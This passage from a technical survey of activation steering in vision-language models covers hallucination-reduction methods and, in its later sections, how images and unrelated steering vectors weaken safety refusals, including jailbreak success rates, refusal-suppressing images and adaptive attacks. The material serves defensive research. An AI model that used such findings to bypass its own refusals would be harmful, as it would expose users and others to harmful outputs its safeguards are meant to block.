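| Blue banana, (1, 0.2) | blue 0.7, yellow 1.0: "yellow" | blue 1.2, yellow 1.0: "blue" | blue 1.5, yellow 1.0: "blue" |
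| Yellow banana, (1, −0.1) | blue 0.4, yellow 1.0: "yellow" | blue 0.9, yellow 1.0: "yellow" | blue 1.2, yellow 1.0: "blue" |

Steering at any strength above 0.3 corrects the model's answer about the blue banana, but above 0.6 it also makes the model call the yellow banana blue. A researcher who tuned the strength only on pictures the model gets wrong would see no difference between 0.5 and 0.8, so the tuning set has to include pictures the model already gets right.

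The vector moves both states by the same amount. It corrects the answer for the blue banana without spoiling the other answer only because the blue banana's state started closer to the boundary. If the encoder had lost the colour and both pictures had produced the state (1, −0.1), any steering strength that corrected the first answer would also have made the second one wrong.

### Editing the prompt or the answer

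The choice of token positions matters because of how models save computation. A model first processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores each position's keys and values, the vectors $k$ and $v$ in the attention formula, in a key-value cache. Each later step computes only the newest token, which reads the cached keys and values of earlier tokens.

Suppose a researcher edits the image tokens' hidden states at the output of layer 10 during the first pass. Layers 11 and above then compute different keys and values from those states, and the cache keeps them for the rest of the answer, so a single edit can affect every later word. But the edit happens before the model has written anything, so it can't be adjusted in response to a mistake in the answer.

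Editing each generated token does not change the image tokens' cached keys and values. The model adds the steering vector at every step, which changes the scores for the next word and the cache entry for the new position. An edit after the last layer leaves that cache entry unchanged too, because no attention follows it, so it can affect later words only through the word the model chooses.

An edit that starts with the first generated token can't change a one-word answer, because the model predicts that word from the last token of the prompt. In a long caption, the same edit would affect every word but the first. Code that adds a vector at "all positions" changes the entire prompt in the first pass and one token in each later pass. Interventions in two papers can therefore be quite different even if they use the same vector and layer. Turning the steering off partway through an answer doesn't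 undo earlier edits, because their effects remain in the cache.

### A vector for stable features and a vector for accurate captions

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduced Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI), which later papers use as a baseline, in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*. They first added noise to images and found that about 15% of the vision encoder's features varied a lot. Averaging the features over many noisy copies of an image reduced hallucination, although noise alone increased it.

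Averaging requires many passes through the encoder for every new picture, so VTI estimates its effect in advance. For each example picture, Liu, Ye and colleagues hid random patches in 50 different ways, averaged the resulting encoder states, and subtracted the states for the intact picture. They then kept the first principal component of these differences, the direction that accounts for the most variation, instead of the mean. They describe the masking as hiding a few patches but give the mask ratio as 0.99. If that is the share of patches hidden, the averages come from almost entirely masked pictures, and it is less clear that the vector represents stable features.

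The textual vector comes from pairs of captions, one accurate and one with hallucinations added by a GPT model. VTI uses 50 examples in total. It adds the visual vector to every position in every layer of the encoder, and the textual vector to every layer of the language model.

In LLaVA-1.5, VTI reduced the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image from 51.0% to 35.8%. The visual vector alone reduced it to 43.2%, and the textual vector alone to 41.0%. With OPERA, a decoding method that penalises over-reliance on a few earlier tokens, the share was 47.0%. VTI made the captions about 8% shorter, but they mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present. VTI also raised accuracy on POPE from 79.8% to 86.5% in LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% in InstructBLIP and from 83.5% to 85.2% in Qwen-VL.

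Liu, Ye and colleagues used the same vectors across benchmarks but varied their strengths. For captions, they used 0.2 for the visual vector and 0.4 for the textual one, partly to keep the captions at a similar length. Elsewhere they used 0.9 for both. A deployed system would receive both kinds of request, so it would need a way to choose between these settings.

### Removing the prior from the vector

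Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REVIS*, argue that vectors like these mix visual information with the language prior, so that strengthening one also strengthens the other. They build two vectors from 100 pictures with captions. The raw visual vector is the average difference between the model's state after an accurate caption with the picture and its state after the same caption without it. The prior vector uses no pictures at all: it is the difference between the state after a hallucinated caption and the state after a refusal such as "I don't know". They then subtract the part of the first that lies along the second:

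$$v_{\text{vis}}=v_{\text{raw}}-\frac{v_{\text{raw}}\cdot v_{\text{prior}}}{\lVert v_{\text{prior}}\rVert^2}\,v_{\text{prior}}$$

In the banana example, suppose $v_{\text{raw}}=(1,1)$ and $v_{\text{prior}}=(1,0)$. Adding half of $v_{\text{raw}}$ to the blue banana's state gives (1.5, 0.7), where "blue" scores 1.45 and "yellow" scores 1.5, so the answer is still wrong. Subtracting $v_{\text{prior}}$ from $v_{\text{raw}}$ leaves (0, 1), and adding half of that instead corrects the answer.

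Wu and colleagues found that the raw vector degraded the output at strengths above 0.5. At about 0.7, the model produced empty or endlessly repeated text, and the CHAIR score fell to zero because the captions had little content and named no absent objects. The adjusted vector remained stable at higher strengths. However, the subtraction removes only one direction, and the prior may occupy others. The prior vector also contains the general difference between describing something and refusing to, so subtracting it may remove more than the tendency to guess.

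At each step, REVIS measures the cosine similarity between the current hidden state and the visual vector. It adds the vector only when the state looks ungrounded, meaning the similarity is below a threshold set from correct answers. The default threshold appears to be set so that a fifth of those correct answers would also trigger the intervention. Without the threshold, LLaVA-1.5 fell into endless repetition, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B performed about as well as with it.

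Wu and colleagues report accuracy and recall (the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes") on POPE. Because half of the questions concern present objects, the share of absent objects that the model affirms follows from these two numbers:

$$\text{false "yes" rate}=1+\text{recall}-2\times\text{accuracy}$$

For unsteered Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the adversarial questions, this gives $1+0.7987-2\times0.8710=0.057$. The table shows percentages before and after steering, and its last two columns are for the adversarial questions.

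| Model | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among all mentioned | Present objects missed | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31 → 25 | 8.1 → 8.2 | 20.1 → 13.6 | 5.7 → 10.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30 → 26 | 7.5 → 6.3 | 18.8 → 15.9 | 7.5 → 9.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54 → 30 | 15.8 → 14.2 | 21.8 → 16.8 | 11.8 → 16.2 |

Accuracy on POPE rose in all three models, but only because they detected more of the objects that were present. They also answered "yes" for more objects that were absent, which is the error REVIS is meant to reduce. The vector seems to have made "yes" more likely in general.

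The caption results are better, although less certain than they look. The paper's headline figure is a reduction of about 19% compared with state-of-the-art methods, but it actually compares REVIS with ordinary decoding (25% against 31%). The best competing method reached 29%, so the reduction relative to that method is about 14%. All the per-caption rates are whole percentages, which suggests a test on 100 captions and a difference of six captions from ordinary decoding. When Wu and colleagues varied the strength from 1.0 to 2.0, the rate moved between 25% and 30% without a clear pattern, and the setting they report, 1.6, gave 25%. The fall in LLaVA-1.5 is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

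REVIS is cheap to run. Each token took about 0.025 seconds, the same as without steering, while contrastive decoding took about 0.05.

### A new vector for each picture

A fixed vector can't represent the particular object that a question is about. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Introspection*, therefore compute one while the model answers. Their method, VLI, works as follows:

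1. Run the model with the picture and without it, and measure how much the two sets of word probabilities differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, continue.
2. Find the word whose probability the picture raises most.
3. Use a few attention heads to locate the part of the picture linked to that word. Liu, Yang and colleagues choose these heads beforehand by checking, on pictures with annotated objects, which heads attend to the right region.
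4. Make two new pictures with an inpainting model, which fills in missing areas. One keeps only the located region and the other keeps only the background.
5. Run the model on both, subtract the background states from the region states, and add half of the difference to the current hidden state in every layer.

In its first step, VLI treats a large difference between the runs with and without the picture as a sign of hallucination, but a model that ignores the picture will produce a small difference. Suppose the picture shows something blue, but without it a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 and "blue" 0.05. If the model still gives "yellow" 0.9 when it has the picture, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which VLI uses to measure the difference, is about 0.005. This is far below the threshold of 0.1, so VLI would not correct the wrong answer. If the model correctly gives "blue" 0.9,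 the divergence is about 0.43, and VLI would intervene even though the answer is right.

The benchmark results still improved. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 58.3% to 45.6% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 40.6% to 34.4% (a difference of six questions) in Qwen3-VL. POPE accuracy on the standard pictures rose from 83.8% to 89.6% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 91.1% to 92.6% in Qwen3-VL. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that LLaVA-1.5's false "yes" rate fell from roughly 18% to 7%, a real reduction in object hallucination, while the number of present objects it recognised stayed almost the same. In Qwen3-VL the rate stayed at about 2.4%, and accuracy rose because the model recognised more present objects.

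Most of the gain depends on the two edited pictures. Removing the region-only picture raised LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 45.6% to 53.4%, and removing the background-only picture raised it to 50.3%. Too much steering was also harmful here, with a rate of 52.7% at a strength of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

VLI also has a final step that divides all the word scores by a number above one when the model seems overconfident. The hallucination rate was 1.5 points higher without this step. But the experiments use greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring word, and dividing every score by the same number can't change which word that is. The difference probably comes from variation in the grading or some other difference between the runs, so effects of that size on this benchmark are weak evidence of a real improvement.

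The method requires a lot of computation because it needs a second run without the picture throughout, plus two more runs and the inpainting model whenever it intervenes. Liu, Yang and colleagues run these in parallel to save time, but this takes much more GPU memory.

Both later papers also tested VTI on LLaVA-1.5, and their results depend heavily on the starting point. The table gives accuracy on POPE in per cent.

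| Tested in | Without VTI | With VTI |
|---|---|---|
| The original VTI paper | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| The VLI paper | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| The REVIS paper | 85.6 | 84.9 |

The three baselines differ by up to 5.8 points, about as much as the methods' reported gains. One reason may be that the original paper used beam search, which keeps several candidate answers, while the other two used greedy decoding. VTI also did worse in newer models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Wu and colleagues found that it reduced the share of short captions mentioning an object absent from the image from 14% to 9%, but raised the share for long captions from 31% to 35% and lowered a general ability score from 70.2 to 56.4. These figures may somewhat understate VTI's performance, because a team has less reason to tune a rival method well.

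### Steering one feature at a time

A difference of means can combine many properties. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to separate them. The network takes a hidden state $h$, rewrites it as a long list of feature activations $a$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the state from that list:

$$a=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets weak activations to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the original space, and training adjusts the columns so that a few at a time are enough to rebuild a typical state. In the simplest version, training minimises

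$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous activations. Other versions drop the second term and allow only the $K$ strongest features to be active.

The autoencoder's features come without labels, so Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, identify each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. If they all show pencils, it is probably a pencil feature. To find clear features automatically, they score each one by how similar its activating pictures are. In a study with 71 people, participants' judgments of which of two features was more focused matched the scores in 79% of cases, and in 93.5% when the two scores were far apart.

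To steer LLaVA-1.5, Pach and colleagues attached an autoencoder to the output of its vision encoder, set one feature to a chosen value in every image token, and passed the reconstructed vectors to the language model. They gave the model a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the pencil feature, the poem became about pencils. When they gave it a photograph of a laptop and a pencil holder and set the laptop feature to a negative value, the model first described the laptop as a computer monitor and then stopped mentioning it, but it continued to describe the pencils.

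They also asked for one-word descriptions and measured the similarity between each word and the pictures that activate the steered feature. With white pictures, this similarity rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Random pairs of words and pictures scored 0.185 on average and correct pairs 0.283, so the words given under steering came fairly close to naming the feature.

This steering controls what the model reports seeing, which is different from making its reports more accurate. A poem about pencils in response to a white picture is an object hallucination, and the laptop that disappeared from the description was really there. Pach and colleagues didn't test their method on a hallucination benchmark. To correct a hallucination with it, an engineer would first need to know which object the model was wrong about.

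The reconstruction also introduces errors. In one comparison, an autoencoder explained 31.3% of the variance in the vision encoder's states when limited to a single active feature, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50. Fewer active features gave clearer concepts but a less accurate reconstruction. If a model receives $\hat h$ in place of $h$, it loses the remaining variance even when nobody changes a feature, and the lost information could include the small print or the third leg that a question asks about.

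The loss is avoidable. Changing feature $k$ from $a_k$ to $\alpha$ moves the reconstruction by exactly $(\alpha-a_k)\,d_k$, where $d_k$ is the feature's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. An engineer can add that amount to the original state and discard the reconstruction:

$$h'=h+(\alpha-a_k)\,d_k$$

The result is a steering vector whose strength depends on how active the feature already was.

### Finding features by comparing models

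An autoencoder may produce hundreds of thousands of features, many of them unrelated to images. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, narrow them down by examining what changed when a text-only language model learned to use images. Their method, MMDiff, takes an autoencoder trained on the text-only model and continues training it on the vision-language model's hidden states. Because the second autoencoder starts from the first, each feature can be compared with its counterpart.

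They keep a feature if its direction has rotated more than most and it responds to visual input. For a particular skill, such as judging where objects are, they also require it to be active much more often on questions about that skill than on general ones. Some features might merely respond to words like "left", so the researchers replace the question with a neutral one, such as one asking how the items are arranged, and discard the features that no longer respond. In PaliGemma 2, about 1,400 of 416,000 features passed all the tests for spatial questions.

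To check that the model uses a feature, Batra and colleagues remove its direction $d$ from the text tokens in every layer, replacing each vector $y$ with $y-(y\cdot d)\,d$. In PaliGemma 2, removing one of the top spatial features lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average on the spatial questions linked to it and by 0.1 points on general questions. Removing random features lowered accuracy on the spatial questions by 0.5 points. When they selected features only by how often the features were active, removal lowered accuracy by 15.1 points on spatial questions but also by 25.9 points on general ones, so the model used those features for much more than spatial reasoning.

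The comparison between models seems to matter. For LLaVA-MORE, the researchers trained another autoencoder from scratch on the same data, so they had no counterparts to compare. The ten features that looked most spatial were active on every test question, and removing them did not affect accuracy.

Steering is the weaker part of the evidence. Batra and colleagues computed difference-of-means vectors from an instruction-tuned version of PaliGemma 2 and added them to the version without that tuning. Across ten groups of spatial questions, a vector in a single layer raised accuracy by 9.0 points on average, and MMDiff raised it by 12.6. On questions about text in images, the gains were 2.2 and 4.0 points. These experiments show that steering can give a less-trained model some of the abilities of a better-trained one, but not that it can improve the better-trained one. None of them measured object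 hallucination.

### What determined the layer

Understanding how a model gets from an image to an answer should help researchers decide where to steer, if it is useful at all. The methods above chose those places in different ways.

| Method | Where it edits | What determined the site |
|---|---|---|
| VTI | Every layer of the encoder and the language model | No selection |
| REVIS | One late layer of the language model | A search over layers, using 100 calibration pictures |
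| VLI | Every layer of the language model | No selection of layers; attention heads select the region of the picture |
| Pach and colleagues | The output of the vision encoder | The model's design |
| MMDiff | The layers that contain the selected features | Analysis of the features |

MMDiff comes closest to basing its intervention on mechanistic findings. It beat single-layer steering by 3.6 points on spatial questions. Half of that gain came from steering in the layers where Batra and colleagues had found relevant features, and half from adding a feature's own direction. But steering in several layers also applies a larger total change than steering in one. Without a comparison that adds the same vectors in an equal number of other layers, the first half of the gain could come from the extra steering instead of the choice of layers.

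REVIS searches backwards from the last layer and stops at the first one where correct answers are, on average, closer to the visual vector than wrong answers. This rule shows only where the vector can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though Wu and colleagues describe the Layer it finds as the depth at which the model suppresses visual information. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the rule selected layer 27. Of the five layers compared (23 to 27), this was the only one where steering improved POPE accuracy; steering at the other four reduced it.

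By layer 27 the model has nearly finished computing the answer. At most one layer follows the edit, depending on whether the count starts at 0 or 1. A vector added there can do little to change what the model takes from the image, and mostly makes some words more likely than others. This would explain why REVIS increased both correct and false "yes" answers. Wu and colleagues found this layer by searching, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had found the early layer behind their 3.8-point gain. No analysis of the route predicted either layer.

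## Keeping refusals working when an image is present

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly from text. A model that refuses such a request may comply when a picture accompanies it, even an irrelevant one. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) measured this with 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless photograph that the model didn't need. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the requests with the photograph, 5.5% when a caption replaced the photograph, and 1.9% with the request alone. With a blank image the rate was 56.9%, so the picture's content made little difference.

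The effect varies a lot. In the 13B version of the same model, photographs raised the unsafe rate from 0.7% to 31.8%. On a second set, of jailbreak prompts (written to get around a model's refusals), photographs raised the 7B model's rate only from 12.7% to 21.5%.

### What the image does to the hidden state

Liu, Shang and colleagues plotted the last token's hidden state and found that inputs with an image, even a blank one, formed a separate group from text-only inputs. They argue that safety training worked on text-only inputs and doesn't carry over to inputs with an image. The separation is weak evidence for this, since an image adds many tokens and would probably move the hidden state whether or not it affected refusals.

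Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, therefore measured the direction of the shift. They paired each request containing a picture with a text version in which a caption replaced the picture. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, probes on the middle layers classified text requests as harmful or harmless with about 90% accuracy. Probes trained and tested on the picture versions were about 65% accurate. When applied to the picture versions, the text-trained probes labelled about 95% of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones.

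Zou and colleagues then compared two vectors, one from the average state for harmful text to the average state for harmless text, and one from the text versions of harmful requests to their picture versions. For requests the model answered, the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.7, so a large part of the shift caused by the picture was towards the harmless side. For requests it refused, the similarity was below 0.2. Blank images also moved the state towards the harmless side. This doesn't prove that the shift caused the model to comply, because they sorted the requests by outcome, and the two groups may also differ in topic or wording.

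Some of these failures may instead occur because the model doesn't pass information about the picture to the last token. Many of the requests, such as a question about how to make "this product", are harmless without the picture, so nothing would then trigger a refusal. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Attention Misses Visual Risk* by asking LLaVA-1.5-7B how to make the item in the image, with pictures of either everyday objects or weapons. The hidden states for the two sets were hard to tell apart, and the model's attention to the objects was low. Adding a one-sentence description of the picture to the prompt increased that attention and made the hidden states easier to tell apart.

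Park and colleagues attribute the problem to low attention to the object. But the added description also names the danger, and that text alone could separate the states. Removing the image while keeping the description reduced the separation, so the image also contributes. Raising attention to the object without adding a description would test their explanation more cleanly.

Refusals therefore probably fail in two ways. An image seems to weaken the refusal a model would otherwise give to a harmful text request. If the harm is in the image itself, the model may fail to use what it sees, as in the banana example. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) suggests a possible cause of the first failure. Across several open models, those with a larger gap between image and text embeddings tended to behave less safely, and the gap appeared in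 pretraining and persisted through fine-tuning.

### The refusal direction, and why it can't go everywhere

A refusal direction is a steering vector that makes refusals more likely. Researchers usually compute it as a difference of means, using a method that Arditi and colleagues introduced for text-only models in 2024:

$$r_\ell=\operatorname{mean}\big(h_\ell^{\text{harmful}}\big)-\operatorname{mean}\big(h_\ell^{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

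The hidden states come from the last token of the prompt. Researchers compute a candidate vector for each of several layers and keep the one that controls refusals best on a validation set. Zou and colleagues' vector from harmful to harmless text is the same difference with the opposite sign. Other researchers subtract the average state for inputs the model answered from the average for inputs it refused. The difference between harmful and harmless inputs represents whether a request is harmful, while the difference between refused and answered inputs represents whether the model refuses it. These can differ because a model may recognise a harmful request but answer it anyway.

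Adding this vector to every input can make the model refuse harmless requests, just as too much steering made it call the yellow banana blue. Suppose a model refuses when the component of its state along $r$ is above zero. A harmful request with a picture is at −0.5, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program is at −0.8, and a question about a recipe is at −3. Adding 1 to each makes the model refuse both the harmful request and the question about the program. The model still answers the recipe question, which is now at −2, so a test made only of such questions would show no side effect.

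Safety prompts have the same problem. Zou and colleagues found that a prompt telling the model to check for danger moved both harmless and harmful requests towards the harmful side. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Park and colleagues found that a safety prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusals from 4.0% to 46.0%. With AutoSteer, which steers only when an input passes a risk threshold, the rate was 62.4%, so a threshold helps only if the risk estimate is good.

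### Removing the shift that the image causes

Liu, Shang and colleagues estimate the shift by running the request once without a picture and once with a meaningless one. Their method, CMRM, adds the difference to the state for the real picture:

$$h^{*}=h_{\text{picture}}+\alpha\,\big(h_{\text{text}}-h_{\text{meaningless}}\big)$$

If the user's picture is blank and $\alpha$ is 1, the other states cancel to leave $h_{\text{text}}$, so the method restores the text-only state. The formula therefore nearly guarantees the low unsafe rate with blank images, 1.2%. The drop in the unsafe rate with real photographs, from 61.5% to 3.2%, is more informative. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.0% to 66.1%.

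CMRM can restore a refusal only if the model would have refused the text alone. It can't help much with a prompt like "How do I make this?", which is harmless without the picture.

Zou and colleagues' method, ShiftDC, uses a caption to bring the picture's content into the comparison. The model first describes the picture, then runs on the request with this caption in place of the picture. The shift is $m=h_{\text{picture}}-h_{\text{caption}}$, and ShiftDC removes only the part that lies along the safety vector $s$, which points from harmful to harmless:

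$$\hat h=h_{\text{picture}}-\frac{m\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s$$

If $s$ is the first coordinate, the caption gives the state (−2, 0), and the picture gives (1, 3), then the shift is (3, 3) and the corrected state is (−2, 3). ShiftDC replaces the position along $s$ with its value from the captioned run and keeps everything else the picture contributed. If the caption fails to mention the dangerous object, the captioned run has no harmful value to restore.

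On MM-SafetyBench, which covers 13 categories of harmful request, ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) from 70.5% to 43.6% for pictures that combine an illustration with written words. Zou and colleagues report separate results for eight of the categories, where the average fell from 53% to 10%. If all 13 categories have equal weight, the other five must have averaged about 98% before the correction and 97% after it. The model may never have learned to refuse requests in those five. The scoring may also have contributed to these high rates, because it counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful.

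Results from the same benchmark complicate the explanation based on the shift. Attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B succeeded 45.4% of the time when the pictures had no writing in them, compared with 49.2% for text requests. The success rate was also lower with these pictures for two of the other four models. An image doesn't always weaken refusals, and here the words written in it seem to matter more.

ShiftDC barely changed the score on MM-Vet, a set of 218 open-ended questions about pictures, lowering it from 30.5 to 30.4. AdaShield, a safety-prompt method, had 13% attack success on the eight listed categories, close to ShiftDC's 10%, but lowered the MM-Vet score to 27.2. Zou and colleagues also found that ShiftDC rarely caused models to label harmless inputs as unsafe, but they tested this on ordinary questions about images, which, like the recipe question, are far from the boundary.

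### Scaling the edit by estimated risk

Park and colleagues' method, MoRAS, decides how much to steer for each request:

1. The model writes one sentence about the picture. MoRAS adds this sentence and a safety prompt to the request.
2. The model produces the first three tokens of an answer to this expanded request. MoRAS measures how similar their word probabilities are to those of typical refusals, and converts the similarity $S$ into a risk score between 0 and 1.
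3. The model answers the original request, and MoRAS moves the hidden states of the first three answer tokens towards the average state for refusals, $\mu$, in proportion to the risk.

$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(S-S_b)}},\qquad h'=h+\text{risk}\cdot(\mu-h)$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $\alpha$ is about 16 and the baseline $S_b$ is 0.71. A similarity of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.03, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.95. The vector $\mu-h$ depends on the request, unlike a global refusal direction.

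Park and colleagues tested whether fitting the vector to the request helps by comparing fitted and global vectors with the same risk scaling. They report that at layer 14 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average attack success rate was 36.6% with the global vector and 13.1% with the fitted one. However, their detailed results for five benchmarks average 29.2% and 10.5%. The reported averages match the five-benchmark totals divided by four, so they probably divided by the wrong number. With either pair of averages, the fitted vector reduces attack success by about 64% compared with the global one.

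The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the vector's direction from the effect of its length. The edit can be written as $h'=(1-\text{risk})\,h+\text{risk}\cdot\mu$, so at a risk of 1 the fitted vector replaces the state with the average refusal state, $\mu$. The global vector has a fixed length and may not move the state that far. The final version of MoRAS steers at the last layer, so a high risk score makes the model begin with a standard apology almost regardless of the request. This is close to a classifier that triggers a fixed refusal, and most of the method's success must come from the risk score.

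Another experiment supports this. With only the expanded request from the first step and no steering, attack success on one benchmark was 7.1%, compared with 7.6% for the full method and 47.2% with no defence. The full method scored higher on MM-Vet, at 30.5 compared with 28.6. The description and the safety prompt account for the drop in attack success, and applying them through a risk score preserves the model's ability to answer ordinary questions.

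MoRAS raised refusals on XSTest from 4.0% to 7.2%, and on a harder set of harmless requests from 23.4% to 27.7%. These results are far better than those of AutoSteer or a safety prompt. But both sets were written for text-only models, so they are a limited test of how MoRAS handles harmless requests about pictures, such as a question about a pictured kitchen knife.

*SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead scales its edit with a trained classifier. The strength is proportional to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability that the request is harmful. Below $p=0.5$ the strength is negative, so the method pushes the state away from safety to make answers to harmless requests more useful. On LLaVA-1.5, the average attack success rate fell from 62.8% to 5.9% over eight kinds of attack, with 40 requests for each. Zeng and colleagues report that scores on ordinary tasks stayed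 the same or rose by 1–2%. The negative strength adds a risk, because when the classifier misses a harmful request, the method pushes the state away from safety instead of leaving it unchanged.

### Editing only where harmless inputs have nothing

NullSteer, the method that Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, needs no separate risk estimate. It collects hidden states from harmless inputs and finds the directions in which these states have almost no component, known as their null space. A matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a state that lies in those directions, and a second matrix $W$ turns that part into a push towards refusal:

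$$h'=h+\lambda\,W P h$$

Suppose harmless states always have the form $(x, y, 0)$. Then $P$ keeps only the third coordinate. For the harmless state (2, 1, 0), $Ph$ is zero and nothing changes. For the harmful state (2, 1, 1.5), $Ph$ is (0, 0, 1.5), which pushes the model towards refusal. Zhu and colleagues choose $W$ so that harmful examples move towards the states that accompany refusals.

The guarantee holds only for the harmless examples used to build $P$. A new harmless state of (1, 3, 0.1) would get a small push. Zhu and colleagues report that performance on ordinary tasks stopped improving at about eight harmless examples. Eight examples cover at most eight of the several thousand directions in a hidden state, so most new inputs will have components outside them. Thousands of examples would create the opposite problem. Together they would use nearly every direction a little, so the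 method would have to treat small components as zero.

The results on ordinary questions also suggest that the edit affects responses to harmless inputs. MM-Vet scores fell from 32.6 to 31.2 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and rose from 19.4 to 21.1 in MiniGPT-4. If the edit had no effect on these questions, only variation in the grading could change the scores.

Zhu and colleagues tested NullSteer on images altered to suppress refusals. With the strongest alterations, it reduced attack success in MiniGPT-4 from 53.6% to 7.3%. ASTRA, an earlier steering method without the null-space restriction, reduced it to 9.1%. On XSTest, the two methods scored within 0.5 points of each other in all three models. It is therefore unclear how much the restriction adds. Testing NullSteer without $P$ would show this more directly, because ASTRA also differs in other ways.

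NullSteer's vectors also come from images altered in the same way as the test images. ASTRA's vectors come from similar images, and Park and colleagues found that ASTRA cut attack success from 43.1% to 17.4% on altered images but only from 51.6% to 44.7% against a different type of attack. NullSteer could have the same weakness. When the attacker adapted to NullSteer, attack success on MiniGPT-4 was 19.3%, compared with 13.6% for a fixed attack of the same strength, so a defence that looks strong against fixed attacks may fail in practice.

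### Safety and utility together

The table gives the main results for each method as percentages, except for the MM-Vet scores. The MoRAS figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| Method | Model | Attack success or unsafe answers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMRM | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5 → 3.2 | ScienceQA 68.0 → 66.1 |
| ShiftDC | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.5 → 43.6 | MM-Vet 30.5 → 30.4 |
| MoRAS | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.3 → 6.7 | MM-Vet 30.5 → 30.5 |
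| MoRAS | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 23.4 → 1.3 | MM-Vet 52.8 → 50.8 |
| NullSteer | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.6 → 10.3 | MM-Vet 32.6 → 31.2 |
| NullSteer | Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.4 → 13.3 | MM-Vet 49.1 → 49.0 |

Readers can't rank the methods from these rows, because the papers used different attacks and scoring. Zou and colleagues and Park and colleagues both tested LLaVA-1.5-7B without a defence on the MM-SafetyBench images that combine an illustration with text. Zou and colleagues counted refusal phrases and got an attack success rate of 70.5%, while Park and colleagues used a model trained to judge safety and got 40.1%. The reported side effects are also hard to compare. For ECSO, a defence that converts images to captions, one team found that the MM-Vet score fell from 30.5 to 25.4, and the other found that it fell to 30.3.

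### When steering for something else weakens refusals

Steering vectors for traits unrelated to safety can still affect refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and hallucination in six text-only models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreak prompts by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

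Those are the extremes, and the average change across all traits and strengths was between 1.5 and 4.2 points for plain harmful requests, depending on the model. With jailbreak prompts, the average was as high as 20.6 points, in the 14B version of Qwen2.5. In that model, one vector for self-awareness raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when combined with a simple attack.

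A trait's meaning predicted its effect poorly. Sycophancy generally made models easier to attack, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them harder to attack. The overlap between the vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, this overlap had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 with the change in attack success, so vectors that pointed away from refusal made attacks more successful. The 3B model showed no such relationship. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the five larger models agree.

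Vectors that point towards refusal also have a drawback. One that made models more hostile to LGBTQ rights lowered attack success but sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues then removed the overlap by subtracting each vector's component along the refusal direction. This should have eliminated the effect if the overlap were its only cause, but in the five larger models it reduced the average change in attack success by only 15–25%. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed component. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one, overlap with a single refusal direction is a good warning sign but doesn't fully explain the mechanism.

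The size of this effect in vision-language models is unknown, but a vector that reduces hallucination changes the same kind of hidden states that refusals depend on. A developer can check how much the vector overlaps with the refusal direction and subtract the overlap with almost no computation. Since most of the effect remained after this subtraction in the text-only models, the developer would still need to measure how often the steered model refuses harmful and harmless requests, with and without images.

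## Testing whether an intervention worked

A benchmark score can rise after an intervention even if the model doesn't use the image any better. The model may just answer "yes" more often, mention fewer objects or sample its words less randomly. A good test rules out these explanations and also checks whether the intervention harmed the model's other abilities.

### The test plan

The checks below are in a practical order, because a method that fails an early check may not be worth the effort of the later ones.

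1. Set test examples aside before choosing the layer, the strength or any threshold. Some of them should differ in kind from the tuning examples. AdaptVis, for instance, lost its largest gain on LLaVA-1.5 when one setting had to serve four datasets.
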